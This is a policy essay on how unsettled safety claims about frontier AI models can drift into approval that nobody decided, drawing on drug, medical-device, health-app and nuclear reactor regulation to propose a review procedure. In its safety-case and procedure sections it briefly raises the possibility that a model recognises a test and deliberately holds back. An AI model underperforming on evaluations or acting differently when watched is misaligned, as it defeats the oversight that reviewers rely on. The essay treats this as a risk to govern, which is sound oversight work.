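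They also want findings to come with explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. In a completion route, a developer may change the safeguards to resolve one open claim and undermine the evidence for another that the reviewer has already settled.

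The White House has set the nearest deadlines. On December 3, 2026, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company has until December 31 to set up a safety team, engage an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

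Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract but hardly enough to negotiate the kind of access Apollo obtained. The auditors may also start up to a month before the standards exist, although Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined standard. CNA's account mentions no minimum level of access for the auditors, no duty to publish their findings, and no consequence if they can't reach a conclusion.

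California is trying to improve the supply of auditors. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations and takes effect on January 1, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Verifiers under SB 813 must have the right expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

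These laws respond to a weakness. Singer and colleagues conclude in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A state can't verify much if few people are both able to do the work and free of ties to the developers.

Such people are scarce. Shortly before the June executive order, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Trump and Biden administrations on AI, jointly called on Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims. *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that Buchanan also advises Anthropic, and the Carnegie report lists Ball as now working at OpenAI. These ties don't make their argument wrong, but an audit system that draws on the same small group needs rules for people who move between developers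 and auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions.

Congress has not yet required audits, but a bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would make them mandatory for frontier developers, according to EY. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. For now, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a government review or confirm that they took part, according to CBS News, so outsiders may not learn that a review took place.

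### Which claims suit a fast route

Evidence from the developer can close a gap quickly if the reviewer can write down in advance which result would settle the claim. This is usually possible when the developer ran too few trials, left out a scoring rubric, or tested an earlier snapshot. Claims about leak rates and simulated intrusions are the best candidates, because the developer can produce results in days and the reviewer can check a sample of transcripts almost as fast.

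Evidence from the developer can quickly resolve conflicting results if someone can name a likely cause. If a model fails with one scaffold and succeeds with another, the developer can run both on the same tasks within a week. It is much less clear what the reviewer should request when a benchmark and a staff survey lead to different conclusions about whether a model could replace a researcher.

Evidence from the developer is unlikely to resolve most open claims about biological weapons quickly, because more scores on knowledge tests would settle little and a laboratory trial takes months. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped Apollo assess Opus 4.6 either.

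Claims about very rare catastrophes depend on a structured argument, which a developer can rewrite in two weeks. Finding a flaw in such an argument can take longer than writing it, so a short deadline for these claims puts most of the pressure on the reviewer.

A completion route is least suitable when the doubt concerns the developer's own conduct, such as whether managers pressed staff to sign off or whether the company left out bad runs. Another statement from the company can't settle such a doubt, so the reviewer needs records and interviews that the company doesn't select. If the company refuses to allow them, the claim should stay open.

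## How does an open claim turn into approval that nobody decided?

A reviewer can leave a claim open while the product goes on sale. Over time, customers, companies and even officials may treat the product as approved, although nobody has decided that the claim holds. This de facto approval usually has no date, so nobody has to defend it as a decision. By contrast, the 60-day drug rule of 1938 gave permission on a known date if the regulator stayed silent.

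It can come about in at least five ways, and only some of them have appeared in AI:

| How it happens | Main example | Seen in AI so far? |
|---|---|---|
| A provisional status has no end date | US non-prescription drugs | Yes, in a mild form |
| Promised evidence comes late | Accelerated approval of drugs | Partly |
| Reviewers rely on an earlier product whose own claims nobody settled | Medical devices | Yes for medical AI; only as an argument for frontier models |
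| Users come to depend on the product | US non-prescription drugs | Mostly predicted |
| People take a finished review for a passed one | Evaluations of AI models | Yes |

### A provisional status with no end date

The 1962 law that required drugs to be effective as well as safe also applied to many medicines already sold without a prescription. There were between 100,000 and half a million of these products, too many for the FDA to check one at a time. In 1972 the agency decided to review their active ingredients instead, in groups such as antacids and sleep aids. Panels of outside experts sorted the ingredients into three categories, according to *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform* (Guo, Kingham and Spangler, 2021). Category I was for ingredients that experts generally recognized as safe and effective, Category II for those that failed this test, and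 Category III for those with too little information to decide.

The panels delivered their last report in 1983, after reviewing about 722 ingredients. They recommended 30% for Category I, 34% for Category II, and the largest share, 36%, for Category III (inconclusive).

Nearly all the products stayed on sale in the meantime. Under rules from 1977, a company could keep selling a Category III product even after the FDA had finished reviewing that group of medicines, if it promised to run the missing studies. If the company then petitioned the FDA to accept the ingredient, it could keep selling the product until the agency answered.

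Three consumers challenged these rules in court. In 1979, federal judge Sirica held in *Cutler v. Kennedy* that the FDA could not authorize the continued sale of Category III drugs. The law allowed the sale of drugs that experts generally recognized as safe and effective, and of new drugs that the FDA had approved. It had no interim class for safe drugs that might turn out to work. The FDA had argued that Category III was not a finding against a drug, that the agency dealt with safety problems separately, and that the system encouraged companies to do more tests. Sirica ruled only that Congress had not allowed this system, and did not call it bad policy.

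He also declined to order any drug off the market. The FDA had to stop authorizing the sales, but it could still choose not to act against them. Sirica recognized that the agency might now informally allow the sales he had forbidden it to authorize, and answered that Congress had created this system.

In 1980, the FDA issued guidance that it would generally leave products alone while the rules for them were unfinished, unless they posed a potential health hazard. According to Guo and colleagues, companies relied on this policy and a companion guide for the next forty years.

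In 1981 the FDA abolished the extra selling time after a final rule, so in theory Category III would end once the FDA finished the rule. *Over-the-Counter Drugs* (2020), a Government Accountability Office report, cites officials who said that finishing a rule took at least six years. In 2016 the FDA had fewer than 30 full-time staff overseeing the program. That year it spent about $8 million on non-prescription drugs under these rules and $1.16 billion on prescription drugs, whose makers had been paying for faster reviews since 1992. The review that began in 1972 was still unfinished in 2020.

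According to figures from the court case, the number of sleep-aid and sedative brands with ingredients provisionally in Category II fell from 28 to 9 between 1973 and 1979, while the number with Category III ingredients rose from 16 to 19. The numbers are small, but they fit the companies' incentives. A company had good reason to drop an ingredient that a panel had rejected, and much less reason to drop one that lacked evidence.

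Congress reformed the system in March 2020. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain nonprescription drugs* required an approved application for Category II drugs after 180 days, unless the FDA extended the period. It lets Category III drugs stay on sale if they meet certain conditions, and sets no end date. The law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *CARES Act Includes Overhaul of Over the Counter OTC Drug Monograph Framework* (2020), says these Category III drugs "remain pending".

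The reform did make it easier for the FDA to close a case. When the agency issues an order on a drug, the company bears the burden of proof, because the FDA must rule against the drug if the evidence is inadequate. If the order concerns a pending drug, companies that submit data must also certify that they have sent all the relevant data they hold, which makes it riskier to leave out bad results. Until the FDA acts, however, the default favors the company.

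Companies can also ask for a decision. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* records the first such request in fiscal year 2024, and none subject to the agency's review goals the following year. A company already selling a drug while the decision is pending has little to gain from asking for one.

Sunscreens show how long a data gap can last after a regulator identifies it. In 2019 the FDA proposed to recognize two ingredients, zinc oxide and titanium dioxide, as safe and effective, and to reject two others. Citeline's *'Data Gaps' Keep 12 Ingredients Off FDA's Proposed OTC Sunscreen Monograph* reports that the FDA wanted more data on the remaining 12, many of them common in products on sale. Until June 2026 companies could use 16 ingredients, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Here Comes the Sun(screen)*. In September the FDA removed two, but it knew of no sunscreen on the American market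 that contained either, according to Vaibhavi M.'s *FDA Removes PABA and Trolamine Salicylate from OTC Sunscreen Monograph* (2026).

The FDA has sometimes closed a case because no evidence arrived. In *Status of Certain Additional Over-the-Counter Drug Category II and III Active Ingredients* (1998), it ruled out a group of ingredients, including mercury compounds in first-aid antiseptics, after nobody had submitted new data or seriously objected. In 2016, 42 years after the first panel reported on such products, it ruled out triclosan and 18 other ingredients for consumer antiseptic washes. An environmental group had sued over the delay and obtained a court-backed timetable. Both decisions show that an agency can close an inconclusive case without proving harm, if it has the staff or someone forces it to act.

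The closest case in AI is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released it with the stricter ASL-3 protections without knowing whether the model needed them, and later made them permanent, so the company no longer had to settle the question. This is a mild form of the problem because the model had extra safeguards, while most Category III drugs continued to be sold as before.

### Evidence that comes late

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness because it has an effect, such as shrinking tumors, that probably predicts a benefit to patients. Unlike Category III, accelerated approval comes with a plan for settling the open claim, since the company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

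In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined how well the plan works. Of 278 accelerated approvals, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those trials were past their planned completion date, according to MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory*. Those 35 are about a third of the incomplete trials but only 13% of all the approvals, a difference that some news reports missed. Four were more than five years late, according to Craven (2022), *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*.

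Counting only unfinished trials leaves out those that finished late. A study that counted both, summarized by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that 54% of 177 trials for drug uses approved between 2012 and mid-2021 missed their due date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials, according to CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*.

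The drug Makena was on sale for 12 years, nearly four of them after its confirmatory trial had failed to show a benefit. The FDA approved it in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth, and the trial finished in 2019, 64 months behind schedule. Most of the participants lived outside the United States, partly because American women could already get the drug and had little reason to risk a placebo. The claim stayed open after the trial because the maker argued that the result might not apply to American women at higher risk. BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reports that the FDA proposed to withdraw the drug in 2020 and pulled its approval in April 2023.

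Early release made the promised evidence harder to collect and easier to dispute. This is a more serious problem than delay, because a longer deadline wouldn't have fixed it.

Not every accelerated approval goes this way. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* later reviewed 24 approvals and found problems with three. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. Two have since left the market. The benefit of the third, eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, was still unconfirmed eight years after its 2016 approval.

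At the end of 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster way to withdraw a drug whose maker doesn't pursue the trial diligently (IntuitionLabs, which sells software to drug companies, describes both changes). Starting the trial first avoids much of Makena's problem, because the company can recruit patients while the trial is still the only way for them to get the drug.

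Evidence has come late in AI too. Anthropic wrote that more powerful models had already appeared by the time laboratory trials on biology finished. Missed deadlines for promised evidence are still mostly a prediction, though, because developers rarely promise a particular test by a particular date.

Delay also affects AI models differently from drugs. Makena was still being sold when its trial ended, so the result applied to a current product. A late result about an AI model may concern one that nobody uses any more, while its successor is on sale with the same claim open. If each study takes longer than a model stays in use, the developer can eventually answer every question, but only after the model in question has been replaced.

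### Comparison with an unsettled predecessor

*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that by July 2026, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled medical devices on the American market (96%) had arrived through the 510(k) route. Under this route, the maker compares the new device to an older one, and both must have the same intended use. If the new device's technology is different, it must also be as safe and effective as the older one and must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

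The older device may have reached the market through the same kind of comparison. Some chains of these comparisons lead back to products sold before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA authority over device safety and effectiveness, so nobody may ever have evaluated the first device. Kim traced the predecessors of WRDensity, a 2020 product that uses AI to assess breast density in medical images. The chain runs from AI products to older devices without AI, and the FDA's records of it go back only to 1991.

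Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose reviewers accept any device whose error rate is no more than 10% higher than its predecessor's, because a smaller difference is hard to detect. After seven devices, the error rate could be 1.1^7, or about 1.95, times the original. Every comparison would have been sound, but nobody would have decided that nearly doubling the error rate was acceptable.

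The FDA can ask for performance data and formally requests more information on most 510(k) files, so Kim goes too far in calling the process "rubber-stamping" and saying it has no testing requirement. But the public evidence is limited. Kim cites a 2024 study in which makers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of AI devices, and a review in which 70 of 86 radiology AI systems performed worse on data from outside their development. A few lost more than 20% of their accuracy. Reviewers can't detect such a drop by checking that two devices have the same purpose.

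Developers of frontier models can similarly argue that a new model adds little risk beyond those already released. For example, Anthropic showed that eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, which was a good reason to think that withdrawing Fable would not keep that demonstration from attackers. But the comparison didn't show that any of the nine models was safe. If reviewers accept each model because they accepted the last one, a claim left unsettled for the first model stays unsettled for all of them.

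Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules that allow some comparison with competitors' models under extra conditions. There is no public evidence that either has released a frontier model mainly on that basis, so a gradual rise in accepted risk remains a prediction. Such a rise also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, small gains from one model to the next count toward the threshold instead of becoming part of a new baseline.

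### Growing reliance

Developers often release a model to a few partners first, then to more customers, and then to the public. At each step more people build their work around the model, so withdrawing it becomes harder, even if nobody has learned anything new about the open claim.

The earlier loss calculation shows how this can change a decision. With a possible harm of 100 and a loss of 2 from delay, a reviewer should wait if the chance of danger is above 2%. Suppose that a year after release, withdrawal would cost users 50. The break-even is now 50/150, or 33%. A reviewer who puts the danger at 5% should have held the model back before release but should leave it on the market now, with exactly the same evidence. (Wider use may also increase the possible harm. The break-even rises only if the cost of withdrawal grows faster.)

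A court has already applied this reasoning to non-prescription drugs. In the 1980s, consumers sued the FDA again, in Cutler v. Hayes, partly for not enforcing the effectiveness requirement. Guo and colleagues quote the appeals court's 1987 answer that removing a drug and then learning that it worked would be "a futile act" and financially disastrous for manufacturers. Wrongful removal does have a real cost, but manufacturers faced it only because they had been selling the drugs before the question of whether they worked was settled.

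For AI, the evidence is mostly forecasts. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that businesses building on the same foundation model would share a single point of dependency. It wanted governments to compel developers and hosting companies to restrict or retire models that prove harmful. Kim describes how dependence might grow in medicine. The FDA allowed the software Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke only for flagging brain scans that a doctor should look at first. If doctors notice that its alerts are usually right, they may start to treat an alert as a diagnosis, a use that nobody has tested.

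The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is a weak test of the prediction because the government acted three days after the public launch, before many customers could have come to depend on Fable. It shows that officials can force a new model off the market at short notice, but not that they would do so after a year of widespread use.

Users of AI models already change models every few months, which counts against the prediction. A customer who has just moved to a new model could probably move back, but that helps only if the earlier model is still available and the same doubt doesn't apply to it.

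### A finished review taken for a passed one

A reviewer can finish work without reaching a conclusion, but readers may take "reviewed" to mean "approved". Apollo Research, for example, ended its work on Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this accurately, but someone who skims the system card and sees an outside evaluator's name may well assume that the model passed a test.

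Government reviews are easier to misread because officials publish less about them. Journalists wrote that the administration had "cleared" GPT-5.6 in July 2026, although officials may only have stopped objecting. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's total of more than 40 assessments measures how much work it has done, not how many of the developers' claims held up.

Medical devices have the same problem, although the FDA has tried to prevent it. The agency "clears" a device it finds equivalent to an older one and "approves" a device only after a fuller review. Under its regulations, a company that uses a 510(k) clearance to suggest official approval is misbranding its product. Kim, a legal scholar who thinks the 510(k) route is far too weak, still calls the 1,247 AI devices "approved", so patients probably use the two words interchangeably too.

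Nobody has measured how often customers or officials misread AI reviews in this way. These misreadings may well become more common at the end of December 2026, when the companies that signed the White House accord are due to have hired outside auditors. Each company can then truthfully say it has an auditor, possibly months before the auditor reaches any conclusion.

### Germany's listing with an end date

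Germany puts a time limit on the provisional listing of health apps. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe health apps, and public insurance pays for them, once the federal agency for drugs and medical devices has listed them. Every app must meet safety and data protection requirements before the agency lists it. If the maker can't yet show that the app benefits patients, the agency can list it provisionally for up to 12 months while the maker runs a study. It can extend this by up to 12 more months if a positive result looks likely. The agency removes the app if the maker doesn't deliver the evidence.

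Most apps that have reached the end of their provisional period have won a permanent listing. Several others have left the list, some because their makers withdrew them. The outcome differs from Category III mainly because an unproven app stays listed only if a German official decides to keep it, whereas an unproven ingredient stayed on the American market until an official finished a rule to remove it.

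Insurers complain that this arrangement makes them pay for unproven apps, at prices the makers largely set themselves in the first year. A short deadline also favors quick studies with modest goals, and an agency can be too generous with extensions. Because the open claim concerns only whether an app works, a wrong listing mostly wastes money and patients' time. Giving a doubtful safety claim the same two years would be much harder to defend.

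### When conditional release is justified

All of these cases began with a reasonable wish not to withhold a useful product while its maker collected more evidence. The inspector general's report, as Craven quotes it, describes the best case for accelerated approval, in which the company finishes its trial promptly, the trial confirms the benefit, and patients have had the drug in the meantime. For someone with a fatal disease, those years may be the only ones in which the drug could help.

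Some evidence also comes only from real use. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, a reviewer needs about 30,000 users, more than almost any pre-release trial can include. In the British tests of TORTUS, a safeguard that worked in a virtual environment made no significant difference with real clinicians. In 2015 guidance quoted by Kim, the FDA argued that collecting some data after release gives patients earlier access to safe and effective devices.

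Whether these benefits are worth the risk depends heavily on how soon the evidence arrives. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, h the harm per year if the product is on sale and the claim is false, and b the benefit per year if it is true. The expected losses until the evidence arrives are:

release now: p × h × (years until the evidence arrives after release)

hold back: (1 − p) × b × (years until the evidence arrives without release)

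Suppose that p is 30%, h and b are both 10, and the study should take two years. The average loss is 6 if the product is released and 14 if it is held back, so conditional release is better. But a company that can already sell its product has less reason to finish the study quickly. If release makes the study take longer than four years and eight months, holding the product back would have been the better choice. That limit allows a delay of 32 months, and Makena's trial was 64 months late.

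Conditional release is therefore easiest to defend when the study has already started. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that cancer drugs with a confirmatory trial under way at the time of accelerated approval won regular approval sooner, sometimes by years. This may be partly because the most promising drugs get the earliest trials, since drugs with larger benefits also won regular approval faster. The researchers suggest that patients and doctors should treat a late trial as a warning sign.

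Someone must also be able and willing to end the release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a "conditional" release of an open-weight model is in practice final.

By these standards, conditional release works well for a claim about how often a hosted model makes mistakes in clinical notes. Mistakes appear quickly, each does limited harm, and the developer can compare the notes with what the doctor and patient said. It works very poorly for a claim that a model can't help a novice build a biological weapon. Ordinary use would show that claim to be false only if a novice built one with the model's help, and a laboratory study might finish after the developer had replaced the model.

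Many claims about cyber capability fall in between. Releasing a model to a few hundred vetted security teams can produce useful evidence within weeks, while so few people depend on the model that it is still easy to withdraw. This works only if someone collects the evidence before access widens.

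## What procedure keeps an open claim from being lost?

British regulators have kept public lists of open questions about new reactor designs for 15 years, as part of a voluntary review called Generic Design Assessment (GDA). A reactor maker submits a design before construction begins, while changes are still cheap, and pays for the regulators' time. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses safety and security, and the Environment Agency assesses environmental protection.

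The current guidance, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), divides the review into three steps:

| Step | What happens | Indicative time |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | ONR and the maker agree on the scope, and the maker lists known gaps and how it will close them | 12 months |
| Fundamental assessment | ONR looks for problems serious enough to rule the design out | 12 months |
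| Detailed assessment | ONR examines samples of the evidence in depth | 24 months |

Before each new step, ONR holds a "readiness review". ONR goes ahead only if it is satisfied with the work on every technical topic (usually 22) and believes the maker can supply what the next step needs. It can defer the step until it receives any missing information.

A full review can end in a final confirmation, an interim confirmation, or no confirmation. ONR gives an interim confirmation when it is largely satisfied but still has significant concerns that it thinks the maker can resolve. It lists these in the confirmation as numbered "GDA Issues". Before ONR gives the interim confirmation, the maker must produce a credible plan for resolving each issue, with dates. ONR won't consider allowing safety-related construction until it has closed them all.

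ONR also records smaller doubts. An "assessment finding" means the general case is good enough but will need more evidence later, for example about the building site or about equipment that a supplier has yet to design. The company that gets the licence to build must deal with the finding. A "minor shortfall" goes on the record but requires no action.

Neither kind of confirmation permits construction, which requires a site licence and a separate consent. Both expire after ten years, and ONR can reconsider them sooner if new information emerges.

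### The EPR and the AP1000

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued its first two interim confirmations in December 2011. It had planned to issue them in June but waited for the lessons of the Fukushima accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse pauses at end of UK reactor generic design approval process*. EDF and Areva's EPR design had 31 open issues, and Westinghouse's AP1000 had 51. ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) lists all 51 by reference number. They range from protection against internal flooding to the design of a single type of valve.

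The two designs then took very different amounts of time, as ONR's closing reports show (the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New nuclear reactors* (2012) for the EPR and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New Nuclear Reactors* (2017) for the AP1000):

| | EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Open issues | 31 | 51 |
| First issue closed | March 28, 2012 | October 14, 2016 |
| Last issue closed | December 7, 2012 | March 21, 2017 |
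| Final confirmation | December 13, 2012 | March 24, 2017 |

EDF and Areva were in a hurry to build, but Westinghouse paused its review in 2011 and resumed it in 2014, with all 51 issues still open. An informal concern would probably have been lost during a pause that long, because the people who raised it move on. A long pause also makes the review harder, because standards change and the maker keeps developing the design.

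To close an EPR issue, ONR staff had to confirm in writing that the makers had sent everything they had promised, answered every question and identified all the design changes needed. A panel of colleagues then challenged the case for closure. If the panel agreed, ONR published a letter saying so. When the makers fell behind schedule, the new schedule went online beside the original. The EPR review as a whole led to 82 design changes, which ONR considered a significant improvement to the safety case.

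Other work could continue while issues were open. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) granted a site licence for two EPR reactors at Hinkley Point C eleven days before it closed the last issue. This did no harm, because the licence alone did not allow construction, and ONR had stated in the interim confirmation that it did not intend to consent to safety-related construction while any issue was open. In the United States, products containing a Category III drug ingredient were already on sale, so there was no similar consent step still to come.

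ONR closed every issue on both lists, and every design that had completed the full process by 2019 received a final confirmation, though the makers of two of the first four designs withdrew them. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't show what ONR would do with an issue that could not be resolved.

Closing an issue could also create smaller ones. ONR recorded 112 new assessment findings while closing the AP1000's 51 issues, which brought the total for that design to 708. These were for the future licence holder to resolve, but NuGen, the company that planned to build the reactors, had not yet applied for a licence. A finding can safely wait for a licence holder if nobody can build the reactor without a licence, but an AI model may already be in use while a finding about it waits.

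After the EPR review, ONR tied the findings to 17 points in the construction schedule, but the builder's own schedule had four. ONR called the mismatch unhelpful and stopped prescribing the dates. For AI, this suggests tying each open claim to a decision the developer has to make anyway, such as whether to give partners access.

### Writing down a doubt

The natural place for such a list in AI is the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and the developer states how confident it is in each claim. In their sketch, the case allows for a year of expected improvement in areas such as prompting and scaffolding, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved by more than that.

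Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a "defeater", because it would defeat the claim if it turned out to be right. The developer can answer a doubt with evidence or narrow the claim so that the doubt no longer applies. Otherwise, someone has to accept it as remaining risk or leave the claim open. Take the earlier claim that a model, working unaided, completes a simulated network intrusion in under 2% of attempts, based on 60 attempts that all failed. The list might begin like this:

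| Doubt | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| With only 60 attempts, the true rate could be almost 5% | Run 89 more attempts | Open until the results arrive |
| A better scaffold might get more out of the model | Try three other scaffolds; none succeeds more often | Answered for those scaffolds only |
| The model may have recognised the test and held back | No accepted test can rule this out | Accepted as remaining risk until September 30, with monitoring of real use |

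The third entry needs the most care. Whoever accepts the risk should sign by name and record why it is tolerable, what would reopen the question, and when the acceptance expires. In a government review, this person should be an official, because the developer benefits from accepting the risk.

ONR is stricter and gives no interim confirmation without a credible plan for resolving every issue. The same requirement would stop almost every frontier AI model, since nobody can yet rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A procedure for AI therefore needs a way to accept some doubts, but this is the easiest part to abuse. Publishing the number of accepted doubts and how often officials have renewed each one would at least make the abuse visible.

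Buhl and colleagues cite complaints that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review. They also find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. A developer will list only the doubts it has thought of and is willing to write down, so reviewers must be able to add their own.

### Agreed experiments and a closed list of decisions

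*Certified Safe* proposes deciding, before anyone has seen the results, what evidence would answer a doubt. It borrows the method from aircraft certification. While a model is training, the regulator and the developer write a list of requirements for release and a plan that assigns experiments to each requirement. In aviation, a requirement can be as specific as emergency lights providing the required level of light for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The developer runs the experiments after training, and the regulator repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing which ones.

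If the regulator's board can't verify that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more experiments or arguments, or decide that the model can't meet the requirement in its current form. The developer may then change the model, which means repeating much of the testing, or change the planned use so that the requirement no longer applies.

Narrowing the intended use takes less work and is often sensible, since a model for 200 security teams doesn't need all the safeguards of a public one. But it also removes an unresolved claim from the file. If the developer later wants a wider release, someone has to remember why the first release was narrow. The board could avoid relying on memory by keeping the dropped requirement on the list as an open claim about wider use.

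The method works only if someone can design a suitable experiment. *Certified Safe* rates the difficulty of doing so as "deep", its label for problems that need significant further work before approval regulation can succeed. It also says certificates do not need regular renewal because AI moves so fast, and it relies on repeated capability tests after release. An open claim needs its own end date, though this approach may be reasonable for a model whose claims are all settled.

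De Mooy wants every government review to end in one of five determinations:

- proceed
- proceed with conditions
- limited deployment
- a bounded delay pending more evidence
- restriction under an identified legal authority

Each would come with written reasons tied to published standards. This would rule out open-ended limits like those on GPT-5.6.

However, all five determinations are decisions about the model. An official could write "proceed with conditions" without stating whether the developer had shown that the model can't carry out an attack. A review therefore needs to record a verdict on each claim as well as a decision on the model.

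### The parts put together

Most of the parts of a workable procedure exist somewhere, but no regulator or developer is known to have combined all of them for AI. The table separates what others have used or proposed from what is inference:

| Part | Used or proposed by | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A separate verdict for every claim | ETSI's pass, fail and inconclusive; ONR's numbered issues | Applying both to claims about AI |
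| A named owner | ONR, which assigns issues to the maker and findings to the licence holder | Naming one person on each side |
| The evidence that would settle the claim | ONR's resolution plans; the experiments in *Certified Safe* | Stating in advance what each result will mean |
| A stop-clock rule | The FDA's requests to device makers | A limit of days instead of months, with one extension |
| Limits on use meanwhile | ONR's bar on construction; the EPA's orders on chemicals; De Mooy's limited deployment | Setting the limits claim by claim |
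| An expiry date | ONR's ten years; Germany's provisional listing of health apps | A period of weeks for an open claim |
| A public statement that the claim is open | ONR's published lists | A standard wording that companies must repeat |
| Appeal | De Mooy | Keeping the limits in place during the appeal |

The public statement should make clear that it is not approval. The Environment Agency did this in a notice about one of the reactors, explaining that its acceptance was interim and that the regulators would be content for construction to begin only once all the issues were resolved.

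De Mooy's appeal would go to a different government authority. The developer would first get a specified way to have any restriction lifted and a written account of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard the reviewer applied, with only narrow redactions for national security.

The procedure also needs a rule for when the review period ends without a determination. De Mooy would let the developer release the model in that case, whereas ONR lets nothing proceed. One compromise is to make each side bear the consequences of its own delay. If the developer doesn't send the evidence, its limited permission lapses. If the reviewer has complete evidence and misses the deadline, the limited permission continues and a named senior official has to decide within a week.

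If that official also does nothing, the burden of proof has to determine the outcome. The limits would stay for a claim about a possible catastrophe, and De Mooy's default would apply to claims about lesser harms. The reviewer should sort claims into these two groups before testing starts.

### One claim from submission to expiry

Suppose a developer submits the intrusion claim on March 2, 2027, with the 60 failed attempts. The reviewer has 30 days, the standard of proof is 95% confidence, and the burden of proof is on the developer. The dates and limits in this example are invented.

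| Date | If the evidence arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The developer files the claim and a hash of the model's weights; the clock starts | The same |
| March 12 | The reviewer records "inconclusive", opens issue Cyber-01, stops the clock with 20 days left, and allows 200 vetted security teams to use the model until April 12 | The same |
| March 19 | The developer sends full logs of 89 more attempts, all failures; the clock restarts | Nothing arrives |
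| March 22 | The reviewer is checking the logs | The due date passes; the developer asks for its one extension and gets until April 1 |
| March 26 | The reviewer records "substantiated" and lifts the limits | The claim is still open |
| April 1 | The model is on general release | The second date passes; the reviewer announces that the permission will lapse |
| April 12 | The model is on general release | The permission lapses and the 200 teams lose access |
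| September 30 | The verdict expires unless the developer renews it | Cyber-01 is still on the public list |

The March 12 entry does the most to keep the claim from being lost. It names the developer's head of security testing and one official as the owners of Cyber-01. It also specifies that the 89 attempts be run on the version the developer filed, with the reviewer's tools, and defines in advance what each result will mean. Only a clean run will substantiate the claim. The public notice might read: "Reviewers have not decided whether this model can break into networks unaided. Vetted security teams may use it until April 12."

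Once the evidence arrives, the review takes 24 days, including seven for the developer to run the tests. The reviewer spends the last week rereading a sample of transcripts and checking the logs against the server's count of requests. The verdict covers only the version, tools and kind of network tested. It expires in September, because someone may have found a better way to use the model by then, or earlier if the developer makes a major change to the model.

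The evidence could also arrive and leave the claim inconclusive, as it would if one of the 89 attempts succeeded. The developer would then lose, because it has the burden of proof. The limited permission would lapse on April 12 unless the reviewer's plan had already provided for a longer run.

A developer that doesn't supply the evidence may have a good reason, such as a shortage of computing power, and can argue on appeal that the request was unreasonable. The appeal body then needs to decide only whether 89 attempts was too much to ask, without judging the model itself. During the appeal, the 200 teams still keep or lose access on the dates already set.

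The claim remains open after April 12. If the developer submits a successor model in June, Cyber-01 applies to it from the first day. The successor should not get another month of limited release while the same evidence is missing. Otherwise a company that replaces its models quickly could stay on the market indefinitely without running the test.

### Is it too slow?

Britain's reactor reviews take years, so they are not an obvious model for an industry that replaces its products within months. The review of Rolls-Royce's small reactor was planned to take 57 months and finish in December 2026, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Under reforms announced in May 2026, the regulators aim to assess a design in two years (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment*, 2026). The two years exclude the initiation step,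 according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, so the reduction is from the 36 months that the 2019 guidance allowed for the other two steps, not from the full 48.

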